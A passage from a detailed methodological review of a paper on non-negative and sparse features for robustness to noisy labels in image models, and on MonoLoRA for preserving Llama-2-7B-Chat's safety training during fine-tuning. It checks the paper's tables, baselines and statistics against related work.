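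The final paper also reports slightly inconsistent gains at 90% noise: 13.7 points on ImageNet-100 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100 in the text, but 13.6 and 9.6 in the table. The figures in the text match the table in the first version, so Zhang and colleagues apparently updated the table but not the text, and the later table is the better one to cite.

More importantly, the spreads may leave out all variation between pretrained networks. Zhang and colleagues mention three runs for an additional table covering noise rates from 0 to 10%, but not which steps they repeated. The main table probably also uses three runs, because its figures and spreads are identical to the additional table's where the two overlap. Pretraining takes much longer than fitting a linear classifier, and their released command for fitting the classifier loads a single pretrained network, so they may have pretrained each network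 once and repeated only the fitting.

Of the 30 accuracies that appear in both versions of the paper, 29 differ by 0.3 points or less, as one would expect if the pretrained networks stayed the same. The exception is the sparse autoencoder's accuracy at 90% noise on CIFAR-100, which fell from 39.1% to 38.0%, a drop of eleven times its stated spread.

Luck in pretraining is unlikely to produce gains of 13.6 points on one dataset and 9.6 on another, but it could produce the one or two points that NCL gains on CIFAR-100 at noise rates up to 60%.

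### Fewer active latents

The autoencoder results are less exposed to this problem, because the sparse code and the ordinary features come from the same frozen network. Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of the 2,048 latents could be active at once on ImageNet-100, with these accuracies:

| Active latents | 0% wrong labels | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 45.9 |
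| 128 | 64.7 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 | 66.1 | 60.6 | 58.6 | 45.7 |
| 512 | 66.4 | 60.4 | 55.7 | 43.1 |
| 1,024 | 66.8 | 60.4 | 55.2 | 38.9 |
| Ordinary features | 66.8 | 60.1 | 54.9 | 34.5 |

At 90% noise, accuracy rises as the code gets sparser until 256 latents are active, then levels off. This is the experiment's best evidence that sparsity affects robustness, since the researchers changed one setting and accuracy changed with it. But they report no consistency scores for the different codes, so we can't tell whether a code with 64 active latents has cleaner dimensions than one with 256, and the result is not yet evidence about monosemanticity.

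The benefit also depends on the amount of noise. Zhang and colleagues write that all these autoencoders help when labels are noisy, but at 30% noise the two sparsest codes did slightly worse than ordinary features. Someone who doesn't know how many labels are wrong would have trouble choosing the right sparsity. (For language models, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports no consistent gain from adding sparse-autoencoder probes to ordinary ones, including under label noise.)

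### Which layer the classifier used

Zhang and colleagues fitted their classifiers to the output of the projector, which is usually discarded. They explain in an appendix that NCL applies its constraint to that output, and that the encoder's output is not guaranteed to be monosemantic.

Zhang and colleagues' clean scores agree well with other work, except for the projector output of NCL. For the encoder output on ImageNet-100, they report 68.6% for ordinary contrastive learning and 69.5% for NCL. Wang and colleagues had found 68.7% and 69.4%. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Zhang and Hu, 2026), by a separate group, reports 68.3% and 69.6% from its own linear probes. For the projector output, Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both report 66.8% for ordinary contrastive learning, but for NCL they report 68.9% and 66.8%, with spreads of only 0.1 and 0.2, respectively.

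The 2.1-point discrepancy is almost as large as NCL's gain at 10% noise. Its cause is not obvious, since both papers describe the same network, projector size and 200 epochs of pretraining for these scores. If 68.9% is the more accurate figure, NCL features are better at this layer even without noise, and part of their advantage under noise does not come from robustness to noise.

The ReLU is one possible explanation. When Wang and colleagues selected 512 of the NCL dimensions, accuracy was 68.9% with the ReLU and 66.7% without it. The lower figure is close to the one Zhang and colleagues report for all 2,048 dimensions. Anyone rerunning the experiment should check whether the classifier received the features before or after the ReLU, because they can be negative before it.

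Under noise, the choice of layer matters more than the choice between ordinary and non-negative training. Zhang and colleagues give these ImageNet-100 accuracies:

| Wrong labels | CL, projector | NCL, projector | CL, encoder | NCL, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 69.5 |
| 30% | 60.1 | 63.9 | 49.3 | 50.6 |
| 60% | 54.9 | 50.5 | 33.0 | 33.7 |
| 90% | 34.4 | 48.1 | 9.7 | 9.8 |

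(The 50.5 is almost certainly a misprint. The main table has 60.8 for the same case, and the first version has 60.6.)

At the encoder output, NCL's gain is 0.9 points on clean labels and 0.1 at 90% noise. Most people discard the projector and use this output, so they get almost no extra protection from NCL against noisy labels. Zhang and colleagues see this as consistent with their thesis, because the features at the encoder output aren't monosemantic and NCL's advantage there doesn't grow with noise.

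That is a fair reading of the NCL columns, but it fits the CL columns less well. At 90% noise, moving from the encoder to the projector raises the accuracy of ordinary contrastive features by 24.7 points, nearly twice the 13.6 points from NCL. The projector output of ordinary contrastive learning has the lowest possible consistency score, so monosemanticity, as Zhang and colleagues measure it, cannot explain the larger gain. Some other property of the projector output makes a classifier much less prone to memorise wrong labels.

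Non-negativity alone can't account for it either, because a standard ResNet-18's encoder output is already non-negative and gave by far the worst results. The scale of the features is a possible cause. With a fixed learning rate and number of epochs, a classifier fits its training labels faster when the features are larger, and the experiment's description includes no step that keeps the two layers' features at the same scale.

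Other researchers had already found that contrastive features resist label noise without any non-negativity constraint. Ghosh (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise*, trained a contrastively pretrained network with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Under heavy noise, this beat the best semi-supervised method of the time by more than 50%. A workshop paper from the same year, *Label Noise Resiliency with Self supervised Representations*, used nearly the same set-up as Zhang and colleagues, with linear classifiers on frozen features from CIFAR-10. Of the five pretraining methods it tested, SimCLR was the most robust and MoCo, another contrastive method, was the least. Robustness can therefore vary considerably between methods that don't try to produce monosemantic features.

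*Uniform Noise Distribution and Compact Clusters* (Xu et al., 2025) argues that self-supervised pretraining gathers the images of each class into a compact cluster, well separated from the others, and that the wrong labels spread evenly over these clusters. In this explanation, which does not involve single dimensions, a classifier that treats each cluster as a unit learns the right label for it.

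Compactness depends on the distances between images, not on the direction of the axes. The axes also don't matter to a linear classifier that starts from zero weights and trains by ordinary gradient descent, because its predictions depend on the features only through dot products between images. Rotating NCL's features would mix all the dimensions together without changing such a classifier's accuracy. NCL's gain must therefore come from how it arranges the images relative to one another, not from the alignment of concepts with dimensions itself. That arrangement may well be a by-product of training for monosemantic dimensions.

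### The classifier's settings

A classifier usually learns what many images have in common before it fits individual mislabelled ones, so its accuracy under noise depends on how long it trains and how tightly its weights are constrained. Two standard precautions are a weight penalty, which discourages fitting single images by adding a multiple of the squared weights to the loss, and early stopping, which ends training once accuracy on held-out images stops improving.

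Zhang and colleagues trained every classifier for 50 epochs and describe neither precaution. They report a weight penalty for pretraining but not for the classifier, and they don't report the classifier's learning rate or whether the accuracies come from the last epoch or the best one. If they chose the best epoch using the clean test images, the results already include a form of early stopping that someone with only noisy labels couldn't use.

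The missing settings matter because sparse features might have roughly the same effect as a stronger weight penalty. With a well-chosen penalty, ordinary features might come close to 48% at 90% noise, leaving little practical reason to prefer NCL for noisy labels. A single fixed setting can also favour one set of features by accident. The fairest test would tune the penalty separately for each set of features and each noise rate, using held-out images with noisy labels.

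The released code would let someone run this test. Zhang and colleagues built it on solo-learn, a library for self-supervised learning, with separate settings files for SimCLR, NCL and the autoencoder, and for clean and noisy labels. It would be sensible to compare these files first. If the learning rate or weight penalty differs between the SimCLR and NCL files, a difference in accuracy could come from the settings rather than the features. A difference between the clean and noisy files may also explain why NCL improved on CIFAR-100 when some labels were made wrong.

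The installation instructions download the repository for the earlier NCL paper instead of this paper's. They also don't link to any pretrained networks, so anyone rerunning the experiments has to start with pretraining.

### Noise-robust training

Many methods handle wrong labels by changing how the classifier learns rather than the features it learns from. Zhang and colleagues tried one, symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a second term to the usual loss with the label and prediction swapped. This limits the influence of any single label that contradicts a confident prediction. They tested it on ImageNet-100 with 95% of the labels wrong, where images of a given class still get the right label about five times as often as any particular wrong one. They found that the robust loss and the sparser features each helped, and that combining them worked best. They show this only in a bar chart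 and only at that noise rate, so it is unclear how much NCL adds to a robust loss when, say, 20% of the labels are wrong.

Li and Wang's benchmark shows how much such methods can achieve on frozen features. They used 25,331 photographs of skin conditions in eight classes and features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network. Their basic classifier had two layers, and they compared it with a linear one and with several noise-robust methods over five runs. The figures below are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy for each class so that common conditions don't dominate:

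| Method | Correct labels | 40% symmetric noise | 40% class-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 62.2 | 40.9 | 48.1 |
| Two-layer classifier | 68.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| Early-learning regularisation | 63.4 | 55.6 | 53.3 |
| Agreement filtering | 66.0 | 51.9 | 56.7 |
| Co-Teaching | 63.2 | 50.5 | 35.1 |

Early-learning regularisation keeps the classifier close to the predictions it made early in training, before it memorised wrong labels. Under symmetric noise, it gained 10.2 points over the two-layer classifier with the features unchanged. With eight classes and 40% symmetric noise, the correct label is 10.5 times as common as each wrong one, about the same ratio as with 100 classes and 90% noise. By that measure, changing the training method gained nearly as much as NCL did under similarly strong noise, although the datasets differ too much for an exact comparison. Early-learning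 regularisation also lost 5 points when the labels were correct, whereas NCL lost none on ImageNet-100.

Agreement filtering is simpler. A linear classifier trains on all the images, and a second trains only on those whose given label matches the first one's prediction. A third classifier repeats the step. At 40% symmetric noise, the first filter kept 39% of the images, and 82% of those had correct labels, compared with 60% before filtering. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a smaller gain from a related approach. Treating images with suspect labels as unlabelled raised the accuracy of probes on a network's intermediate features from 83.2% to 85.2% on images from a new domain.

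Li and Wang used early stopping throughout, and their two-layer classifier still lost 23 points at 40% symmetric noise. So NCL may keep some of its advantage even when the baseline stops early.

### Labels that people get wrong

Li and Wang imitated human mistakes with class-dependent noise, which changes a label to that of a similar condition, for example from melanoma to ordinary mole. If 40% of one class's labels change to a single other class, the right label is only 1.5 times as common as the wrong one, compared with 10.5 times as common as each wrong label under symmetric noise at the same rate. Above 50%, the wrong label is more common than the right one, so averaging over more examples can't recover the right label.

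Even so, the ordinary classifiers in the table did better with class-dependent noise, probably because some conditions are much more common than others in the dataset. It has 12,875 photographs of moles and 239 of dermatofibroma, a rare benign growth. Symmetric noise at 40% would label about 736 moles as dermatofibroma and leave only about 143 dermatofibromas correctly labeled. The factor of 10.5 applies to a single image's label, and is a poor guide when one class is 54 times as large as another. Real datasets often have this imbalance, but Zhang and colleagues' experiment avoids it because the classes in ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100 are roughly equal in size.

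The ranking of the methods also changed with the type of noise. Early-learning regularisation was best under symmetric noise, but under class-dependent noise it did no better than the ordinary two-layer classifier. Co-Teaching, in which two networks choose low-loss training images for each other, fell from 50.5% to 35.1% and recognised no examples of three of the rarer conditions. Li and Wang attribute this failure to the combination of unequal class sizes and class-dependent noise, and they did not see it on a more balanced set of blood-cell images.

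Zhang and colleagues tested NCL only with symmetric noise, so its gains might shrink in the same way. Features that group similar images together are a particular concern. If melanomas and moles activate the same dimensions and many melanomas are labeled "mole", the wrong labels form a consistent pattern, and a classifier that ignores isolated mistakes will still learn it.

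## Fine-tuning a vision model on few or noisy labels

In the frozen-feature experiments, wrong labels could affect only the classifier's 204,800 weights. Fine-tuning also updates the network that produces the features, which for a ResNet-18 adds about 11 million weights. These weights can adjust to individual images, so overfitting is a greater risk. Zhang and colleagues tested whether non-negative features still help in this setting, first with fewer labelled images and then with wrong labels.

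As before, they started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet-100 with ordinary contrastive learning. They then added a classifier and trained the whole network on labelled images for 100 epochs. One version used ordinary cross-entropy and the other used NCE, which passes the features through a ReLU before the classifier. They say they followed the default settings for fine-tuning but don't give the learning rate or batch size.

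### Fewer labelled images

For the first test, they fine-tuned on all the training images or on a random 10, 20 or 50% of them. The points on their plots carry these accuracies, in per cent:

| Share of images | Images per class | Training, cross-entropy | Training, NCE | Validation, cross-entropy | Validation, NCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 127 | 88.5 | 83.6 | 49.2 | 52.9 (+3.7) |
| 20% | 253 | 89.7 | 86.3 | 60.8 | 62.8 (+2.0) |
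| 50% | 633 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 72.2 | 73.9 (+1.7) |
| 100% | 1,267 | 90.5 | 89.2 | 75.6 | 76.1 (+0.5) |

NCE's advantage on validation images grows as labels become scarcer, from 0.5 points with all the labels to 3.7 points with 10% of them. (The paper's introduction gives the gain at 10% as 3.9 points, but the plotted values differ by 3.7.) Zhang and colleagues report no spreads for this experiment. Wang and colleagues found spreads of 0.4 and 0.5 points for other fine-tuned networks on ImageNet-100, so the 0.5-point gain could easily be chance. The 3.7-point gain is probably real, although accuracy at 10% also depends on which images are sampled.

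NCE's gain of 3.7 points at 10% of the labels compares with the 11.6 points that cross-entropy gained when the labelled images doubled from 10% to 20%. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling, using NCE at 10% raises accuracy as much as adding about 25% more labelled images, or roughly 32 per class, and using it at 20% as much as adding about 17% more.

The numbers of images per class are estimates. ImageNet-100 has no official version, as Cui and colleagues note, but one widely used choice of classes has 126,689 training images, according to *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on choosing which images to label. A tenth of that is 12,669 images, or about 127 per class. (*CÆNL* also reports five matches between training and validation images. With 5,000 validation images, these could change accuracy by only about 0.1 points.)

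Zhang and colleagues call this test "few-shot", a term that usually means far fewer labelled images. *VT-FSL* (2025), for example, reports results with one and five labelled images per class, and other few-shot tests use up to about 16. The classes in such tests are also usually new to the network, whereas this network had already trained on the ImageNet-100 images without their labels. Most researchers would call Zhang and colleagues' test semi-supervised learning.

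The result may not hold with one or five images per class. With only one labelled image of a class, a classifier has no positive example for any dimension that is zero in that image, so sparse features could even be a handicap.

### Lower training accuracy, higher validation accuracy

With a tenth of the labels, training accuracy exceeds validation accuracy by 39.3 points for cross-entropy and 30.7 for NCE. Zhang and colleagues conclude that monosemanticity makes a network less likely to overfit. The network trained with NCE does overfit less, but any effective regulariser would produce the same pattern.

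A regulariser is anything that limits how closely a model fits its training data, such as a weight penalty or early stopping. A regulariser that mainly stops the network from memorising individual images lowers training accuracy but raises accuracy on new images. Dropout, a common regulariser that sets randomly chosen features to zero during training, would be an especially useful comparison because it zeroes many features, as NCE does, but doesn't aim to give each feature a single meaning.

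Training accuracy with cross-entropy rose from 88.5% to 90.5% as the training set grew tenfold, which is odd because a network normally fits a small set more closely than a large one. This may be because every run lasted 100 epochs, so the runs with a tenth of the images made about a tenth as many updates. If those runs stopped before the networks had finished fitting, the comparison at 10% of the images partly reflects how fast each loss trains, and longer training could widen or narrow the gap between the losses.

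### Wrong labels

For the second test, Zhang and colleagues used the whole training set with symmetric label noise. These are the validation accuracies from their plot:

| Wrong labels | Cross-entropy | NCE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.6 | 76.1 | +0.5 |
| 10% | 73.3 | 73.4 | +0.1 |
| 20% | 68.3 | 70.8 | +2.5 |
| 30% | 64.5 | 69.6 | +5.1 |
| 40% | 62.0 | 67.3 | +5.3 |
| 50% | 59.7 | 64.0 | +4.3 |
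| 60% | 52.7 | 57.6 | +4.9 |
| 70% | 49.4 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| 80% | 32.7 | 46.2 | +13.5 |
| 90% | 15.3 | 28.3 | +13.0 |

The paper's text gives the improvement as "at most 11.9%", but the plotted gaps reach 13.5 points at 80% noise and 13.0 at 90%. No gap in the plot equals 11.9 points, and relative improvements would be much larger (85% at 90% noise). The first version of the paper also gave 11.9%, so the sentence may describe an earlier set of runs, and the plotted values are better to cite.

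The gain is close to zero at 10% noise, stays at about five points from 30% to 70%, and then jumps to 13, contrary to their claim that it keeps growing with the noise rate. The gain at 30–40% noise matters most in practice, because specialists disagree that often about some medical images. It is slightly larger than the 3.7 points that NCL gained on frozen features at 30% noise.

Both accuracy curves fall unevenly, by six or seven points between 50% and 60% noise but by only 3.3 points between 60% and 70%. Chance therefore seems to have moved these accuracies by a point or two, perhaps in the same direction for both losses because the models were trained on the same randomly corrupted labels.

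Label noise reduces the number of correct labels and also adds misleading ones. Comparing the two tests helps to separate these effects. At 90% noise, about 127 images per class still have the right label, which is the number in the 10% test. The comparison also works at 80% and 50% noise:

| Correctly labelled images per class | Cross-entropy, other images left out | Cross-entropy, other images mislabelled | NCE, other images left out | NCE, other images mislabelled |
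|---|---|---|---|---|
| 633 | 72.2 | 59.7 | 73.9 | 64.0 |
| 253 | 60.8 | 32.7 | 62.8 | 46.2 |
| 127 | 49.2 | 15.3 | 52.9 | 28.3 |

In the last row, including the mislabelled images lowers the score by 33.9 points with cross-entropy and 24.6 with NCE. NCE therefore prevents about 27% of this drop in that row, 41% in the middle row and 21% in the first. If someone could find the mislabelled images, leaving them out would help much more than changing the loss.

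The 13-point gains occur at high noise rates, where training a linear classifier on frozen features works better than fine-tuning. With 90% wrong labels, a linear classifier on the ordinary network's frozen projector output scored 34.5%, higher than fine-tuning with either loss. At 60% noise, frozen ordinary features (54.9%) beat fine-tuning with cross-entropy (52.7%), and frozen NCL features (60.8%) beat fine-tuning with NCE (57.6%). At 30% noise, fine-tuning was better in both comparisons.

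### A weak baseline

With all the labels correct, Zhang and colleagues' cross-entropy network scored 75.6% after 100 epochs of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of network on the same dataset and got 78.6% after 50 epochs and, in a separate experiment, 77.3% after 30.

They also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the labelled images, and it scored 76.1%. Zhang and colleagues' pretrained networks scored no better, at 75.6% and 76.1%, so their fine-tuning settings seem to have lost most of the benefit of pretraining. A learning rate high enough to overwrite the pretrained weights could do this, as could training for too long. A regulariser usually helps more when the baseline overfits badly, so better settings might shrink NCE's gains with few or noisy labels too.

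### How much an extra projector explains

NCE also helped in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where the baseline was stronger. But they ran an important control as well, which was to insert a projector between the encoder and the classifier. They used all the training labels, without adding noise, and report these accuracies on ImageNet-100:

| | From scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.1 | 78.6 |
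| NCE | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| Cross-entropy with projector | 78.4 | 81.1 |
| NCE with projector | 79.2 | 82.0 |

In training from scratch, NCE with a projector beats plain cross-entropy by 3.1 points, but adding just the projector to cross-entropy gains 2.3 of those points. In fine-tuning, the projector alone accounts for 2.5 points of the 3.4-point improvement. In both cases, about three quarters of the improvement therefore comes from the extra layers, without any constraint on the sign of the features.

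When both losses have the projector, NCE adds 0.8 points when training from scratch and 0.9 in fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues give no spreads for these results. If the spreads are like those of their other fine-tuned networks, which they trained three times each, the 0.9-point gain is a little over twice its standard error. NCE probably has a small effect of its own.

When training from scratch, NCE gained slightly more than the projector did (2.5 points against 2.3) and added no weights, whereas this projector has about 42 million, nearly four times as many as the ResNet-18 itself. Using both gained less than the 4.8 points expected if the two gains were independent, so NCE and the projector may partly be different ways of getting the same benefit.

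Without a projector, NCE's gains of 2.5 and 1.6 points probably came from the non-negative class weights in Wang and colleagues' version, since adding a ReLU to a standard ResNet-18's output changes nothing. With such weights, a feature can only count as evidence for a class, not against it, which may lead the network to learn features that each indicate particular classes. This could plausibly make features more monosemantic, but Zhang and colleagues' formula doesn't include the constraint.

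They may have kept the constraint without mentioning it. If they instead applied the ReLU after a projector, the comparison is fair only if the cross-entropy network had a projector too.

After fine-tuning, the cross-entropy features had semantic-consistency scores of 2.1% and 3.4%. The output of a projector without a ReLU should score 1.0%, as the ordinary contrastive features did. The cross-entropy scores therefore probably come from the encoder, whose output can be exactly zero. If the NCE scores come from a projector, the two networks may have differed in more than their loss.

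Zhang and colleagues describe both the cross-entropy and NCE fine-tuning as starting from ordinary contrastive pretraining. But in their released code, they named the fine-tuning settings files after the pretraining methods (SimCLR, NCL and the sparse autoencoder), not the two losses. If the NCE results came from a network pretrained with NCL, some of the gain would be due to pretraining. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a network pretrained with NCL reached 79.2% after fine-tuning, compared with 77.3% for one pretrained with SimCLR. That 1.9-point difference is larger than the gains Zhang and colleagues report with half or all of the labels.

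Anyone rerunning this work should start by testing cross-entropy plus a projector, first with 10% of the images and then with 80–90% of the labels wrong. With 90% wrong labels, frozen features from ordinary contrastive training were 24.7 points more accurate when taken from the projector instead of the encoder. A projector might therefore also account for most or all of the 13-point gain in fine-tuning.

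### Stronger baselines and larger models

Later work gives little sign that the gains recur with stronger training or at larger scale. In *Rectified LpJEPA*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) compared NCL on ImageNet-100 with a much stronger SimCLR baseline, which scored 83.4% in a linear probe of the encoder output, up from 68.7% in Wang and colleagues' paper. NCL scored 82.6% on the same probe, and 76.9% against SimCLR's 77.9% at the projector output. These probes used all the labels, so they don't rule out a benefit when labels are scarce. Kuang and colleagues also ran few-shot tests on other datasets, but claim only that their own sparse method is competitive.

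The closest larger-scale experiment tested a different kind of robustness. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, on the full ImageNet dataset of 1,000 classes. They wanted to prevent a common side effect of fine-tuning, which usually makes CLIP better at ordinary ImageNet photographs but worse at some unusual images of the same classes, such as artistic renderings.

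They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model's image representations. During fine-tuning, they penalised changes that the autoencoder could not express, as well as any activity in latents that had been inactive for the same image before fine-tuning. The network could therefore strengthen or weaken the concepts it already detected in an image, but paid a price for adding new ones. For comparison, they tried a plain penalty on the squared change in the representation, which involves no sparse features. The last column averages the accuracies on four sets of unusual or newly collected images:

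| | ImageNet | Four other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| Sparse-autoencoder penalty | 82.9 | 64.6 |
| Plain squared penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 |

Across the four test sets, the sparse-autoencoder penalty improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 5.5 points. The plain penalty, a control that was not designed to separate concepts, improved on it by 5.4. Morelli and colleagues call the advantage over this direct regularisation "marginal". As with the projector, the control produced most of the improvement.

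Morelli and colleagues found a larger difference on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. On its shifted test set, the sparse-autoencoder penalty scored 38.1 on F1, a measure that combines missed and false detections, compared with 34.7 for the plain penalty, with a reported spread of 1.6 points. On satellite images, the two penalties tied at 42.8% on the shifted test. They suggest that sparse features help on iWildCam because the original CLIP model scores only 11.0 there and so has to change more during fine-tuning. The plain penalty penalizes all such changes equally, while the sparse-autoencoder penalty lets the network adjust the strength of features that are already active.

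## Low-rank fine-tuning of a language model with sparse updates

Fine-tuning a chat model on a new task, even with harmless data, can weaken its safety training and make it answer more harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues tested whether sparse updates reduce this side effect. Unlike their image experiments, where the risk was that a network would learn wrong labels, this experiment uses correct labels and the risk is that the model will lose earlier training.

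### From LoRA to MonoLoRA

A weight matrix W₀ in a language model turns an input x into W₀x. LoRA's two small trained matrices, A and B, add a second term:

y = W₀x + ABx

In Llama-2-7B, the matrices concerned are 4,096 by 4,096. With a rank of 8, B reduces the 4,096 input numbers to eight, and A expands those eight back to 4,096. Together they have 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. (Many other papers swap the two letters.)

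MonoLoRA puts a ReLU, written σ, at three points in the added path:

y = W₀x + σ(Aσ(Bσ(x)))

Zhang and colleagues gave this formula in the October 2024 version of their paper but left it out of the published one.

For a rank-1 example, let W₀ be the identity matrix, so W₀x = x. Let x = (1, −2), let B add the two entries, and let A multiply the sum by (0.5, −0.5).

| Step | LoRA | MonoLoRA |
|---|---|---|
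| Input to the added path | (1, −2) | (1, 0) |
| After B | −1 | 1 |
| After A | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Added to W₀x | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) |
| Output y | (0.5, −1.5) | (1.5, −2) |

The first ReLU removes the −2 and the last removes the −0.5. The middle one has no effect here because its input is positive.

MonoLoRA can therefore only raise an entry of W₀x or leave it unchanged. Later layers have negative weights that can turn an increase into a decrease, so this restricts the model less than it might seem to.

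The ReLUs also make it impossible to merge the adapter into the model. After LoRA training, W₀ + AB is a single matrix of the original size, so the fine-tuned model runs as fast as the original. MonoLoRA's added path is nonlinear, so no matrix can replace it. For example, a matrix that adds (0.5, 0) for the input (1, −2) must add (−0.5, 0) for (−1, 2), but MonoLoRA adds (1, 0). The extra path therefore has to stay in place whenever the model runs.

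MonoLoRA may not train if it is built exactly from the formula. LoRA normally starts with one of its two matrices at zero, so that fine-tuning begins from the unchanged model. In MonoLoRA, this makes the input to the last ReLU zero for every text. PyTorch treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero, so neither matrix gets a training signal. Zhang and colleagues must have used different starting weights or a different gradient, because their adapters did learn. The GELU trick from non-negative contrastive learning would work, since GELU has a slope of one half at zero.

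### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They added rank-8 adapters to the query and value matrices in every layer's attention mechanism. They fine-tuned one model on SST-2, a task of labeling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another on Dolly, a set of general instructions with written answers. They used 5,000 samples for training and 1,000 for inference. Training ran for 20 epochs on SST-2 (batch size 16, learning rate 0.0001), or about 6,250 updates, and for one epoch on Dolly (batch size 4), or about 1,250 updates.

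They then gave each model prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset for testing safety, and scored the responses with two other models. ShieldGemma-9B scored four kinds of harm, and BeaverTails-7B gave one overall score. Lower scores are better for both. The task score for SST-2 is accuracy in per cent. For Dolly, it is ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer.

| Trained on | Adapter | Dangerous | Harassment | Hate | Sexual | ShieldGemma average | BeaverTails judge | Task score |
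|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | None | 7.66 | 2.88 | 6.14 | 2.64 | 4.83 | 20.9 | 88.65 (SST-2), 10.21 (Dolly) |
| SST-2 | LoRA | 8.48 | 6.91 | 9.43 | 6.77 | 7.90 | 20.6 | 92.78 |
| SST-2 | MonoLoRA | 5.37 | 2.23 | 4.63 | 1.88 | 3.53 | 20.0 | 94.84 |
| Dolly | LoRA | 10.54 | 3.53 | 7.53 | 2.86 | 6.12 | 23.8 | 14.08 |
| Dolly | MonoLoRA | 10.49 | 3.56 | 7.40 | 2.70 | 6.04 | 22.6 | 14.48 |

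Zhang and colleagues conclude that MonoLoRA keeps more of the model's safety training than LoRA does. Most of the evidence comes from one comparison of ShieldGemma scores after training on SST-2. On Dolly, LoRA raised the average ShieldGemma score by 1.29 points and MonoLoRA raised it by 1.21, so MonoLoRA prevented only about 6% of the increase.

They also tested the Dolly models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The original model, LoRA and MonoLoRA all averaged 0.47. LoRA did not lower the average score, so there was no loss for MonoLoRA to prevent.

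### Which differences could be noise

The table gives no measure of spread, and Zhang and colleagues mention no repeated runs for this experiment. We can still estimate some of the chance variation from the sample sizes.

The BeaverTails scores are all multiples of 0.1, which is consistent with the judge flagging 206 of 1,000 responses for LoRA and 200 of 1,000 for MonoLoRA after fine-tuning on SST-2. With samples of that size, the 0.6-point gap could be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points if the two sets of responses are treated as independent. The 1.2-point gap on Dolly could also be due to chance.

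The SST-2 accuracies don't fit 1,000 samples, but they match the 872 sentences of the dataset's validation set exactly, with 809 right for LoRA and 827 for MonoLoRA. Eighteen sentences is about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. (Comparing the models sentence by sentence would give a more precise answer.)

ShieldGemma's scores appear to be average probabilities of harm, expressed as percentages. If so, the 4.4-point gap on SST-2 is at least four standard errors for 1,000 responses, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. The 0.08-point gap on Dolly is too small to be meaningful.

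None of these estimates includes the variation between training runs, which can be large. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) repeated each LoRA run with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests after four epochs on Dolly, depending on the seed. The model, prompts and judge differed from Zhang and colleagues', but a 9-point range makes a 4.4-point gap between two single runs look uncertain.

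### One-word answers and the safety judges

MonoLoRA's ShieldGemma score after SST-2 is 3.53, below the original model's 4.83, so the method must have done more than preserve the original behaviour. The model may well have started giving one-word answers to other questions, because the SST-2 prompt restricts responses to "positive" or "negative" and training lasted 20 epochs.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions often gave single-character or single-word answers to safety questions, and that the safety judge classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Training on very short answers can move a safety score a long way in either direction. The measured harm rate of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after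 LoRA training on multiple-choice science questions, but fell to 5.2% after training on yes-or-no questions.

The gap between LoRA and MonoLoRA on SST-2 could have the same cause, if one adapted model kept giving one-word answers on the safety prompts more than the other did. That would also help explain why the two judges disagree about the gap. Reading a few dozen responses from each model would probably settle the question, but the paper includes none. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity (a measure of how unlikely a text is under another language model) alongside safety scores, because incoherent answers usually have high perplexity.

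Zhang and colleagues list four guidelines for ShieldGemma, all specifying what "the prompt" must not contain or seek. This wording is meant for judging a user's request, not a model's answer. If they used it as listed, some of each score may reflect the harmful question, which was the same for every model. A rerun should use guidelines written for judging responses.

### Counting zeros in the adapter

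For MonoLoRA, Zhang and colleagues counted zeros among the adapter's intermediate values instead of measuring semantic consistency, and took a higher share of zeros as a sign of stronger monosemanticity. The adapter trained on SST-2 had 36.7% zeros on SST-2 text and 45.5% on the safety prompts. The one trained on Dolly had 40.0% and 38.7%. LoRA had none, because sums of ordinary numbers are almost never exactly zero.

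These shares are low. A ReLU whose input is as likely to be negative as positive outputs zero half the time, even before training. MonoLoRA's adapters had fewer zeros than that, so training doesn't seem to have made them usefully sparse. With 40% zeros, about five of the eight units in an adapter are active at a time. Non-negative contrastive features were about 90% zeros.

A count of zeros also can't show what a unit responds to. To check that directly, someone could list the texts that activate each unit most strongly and see whether they have anything in common. This would take little work, because the adapters have only 512 units in total across Llama-2-7B's 32 layers. Even if every unit turned out to be monosemantic, the model's own features would be as polysemantic as before, since MonoLoRA constrains only the added path.

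### Smaller updates

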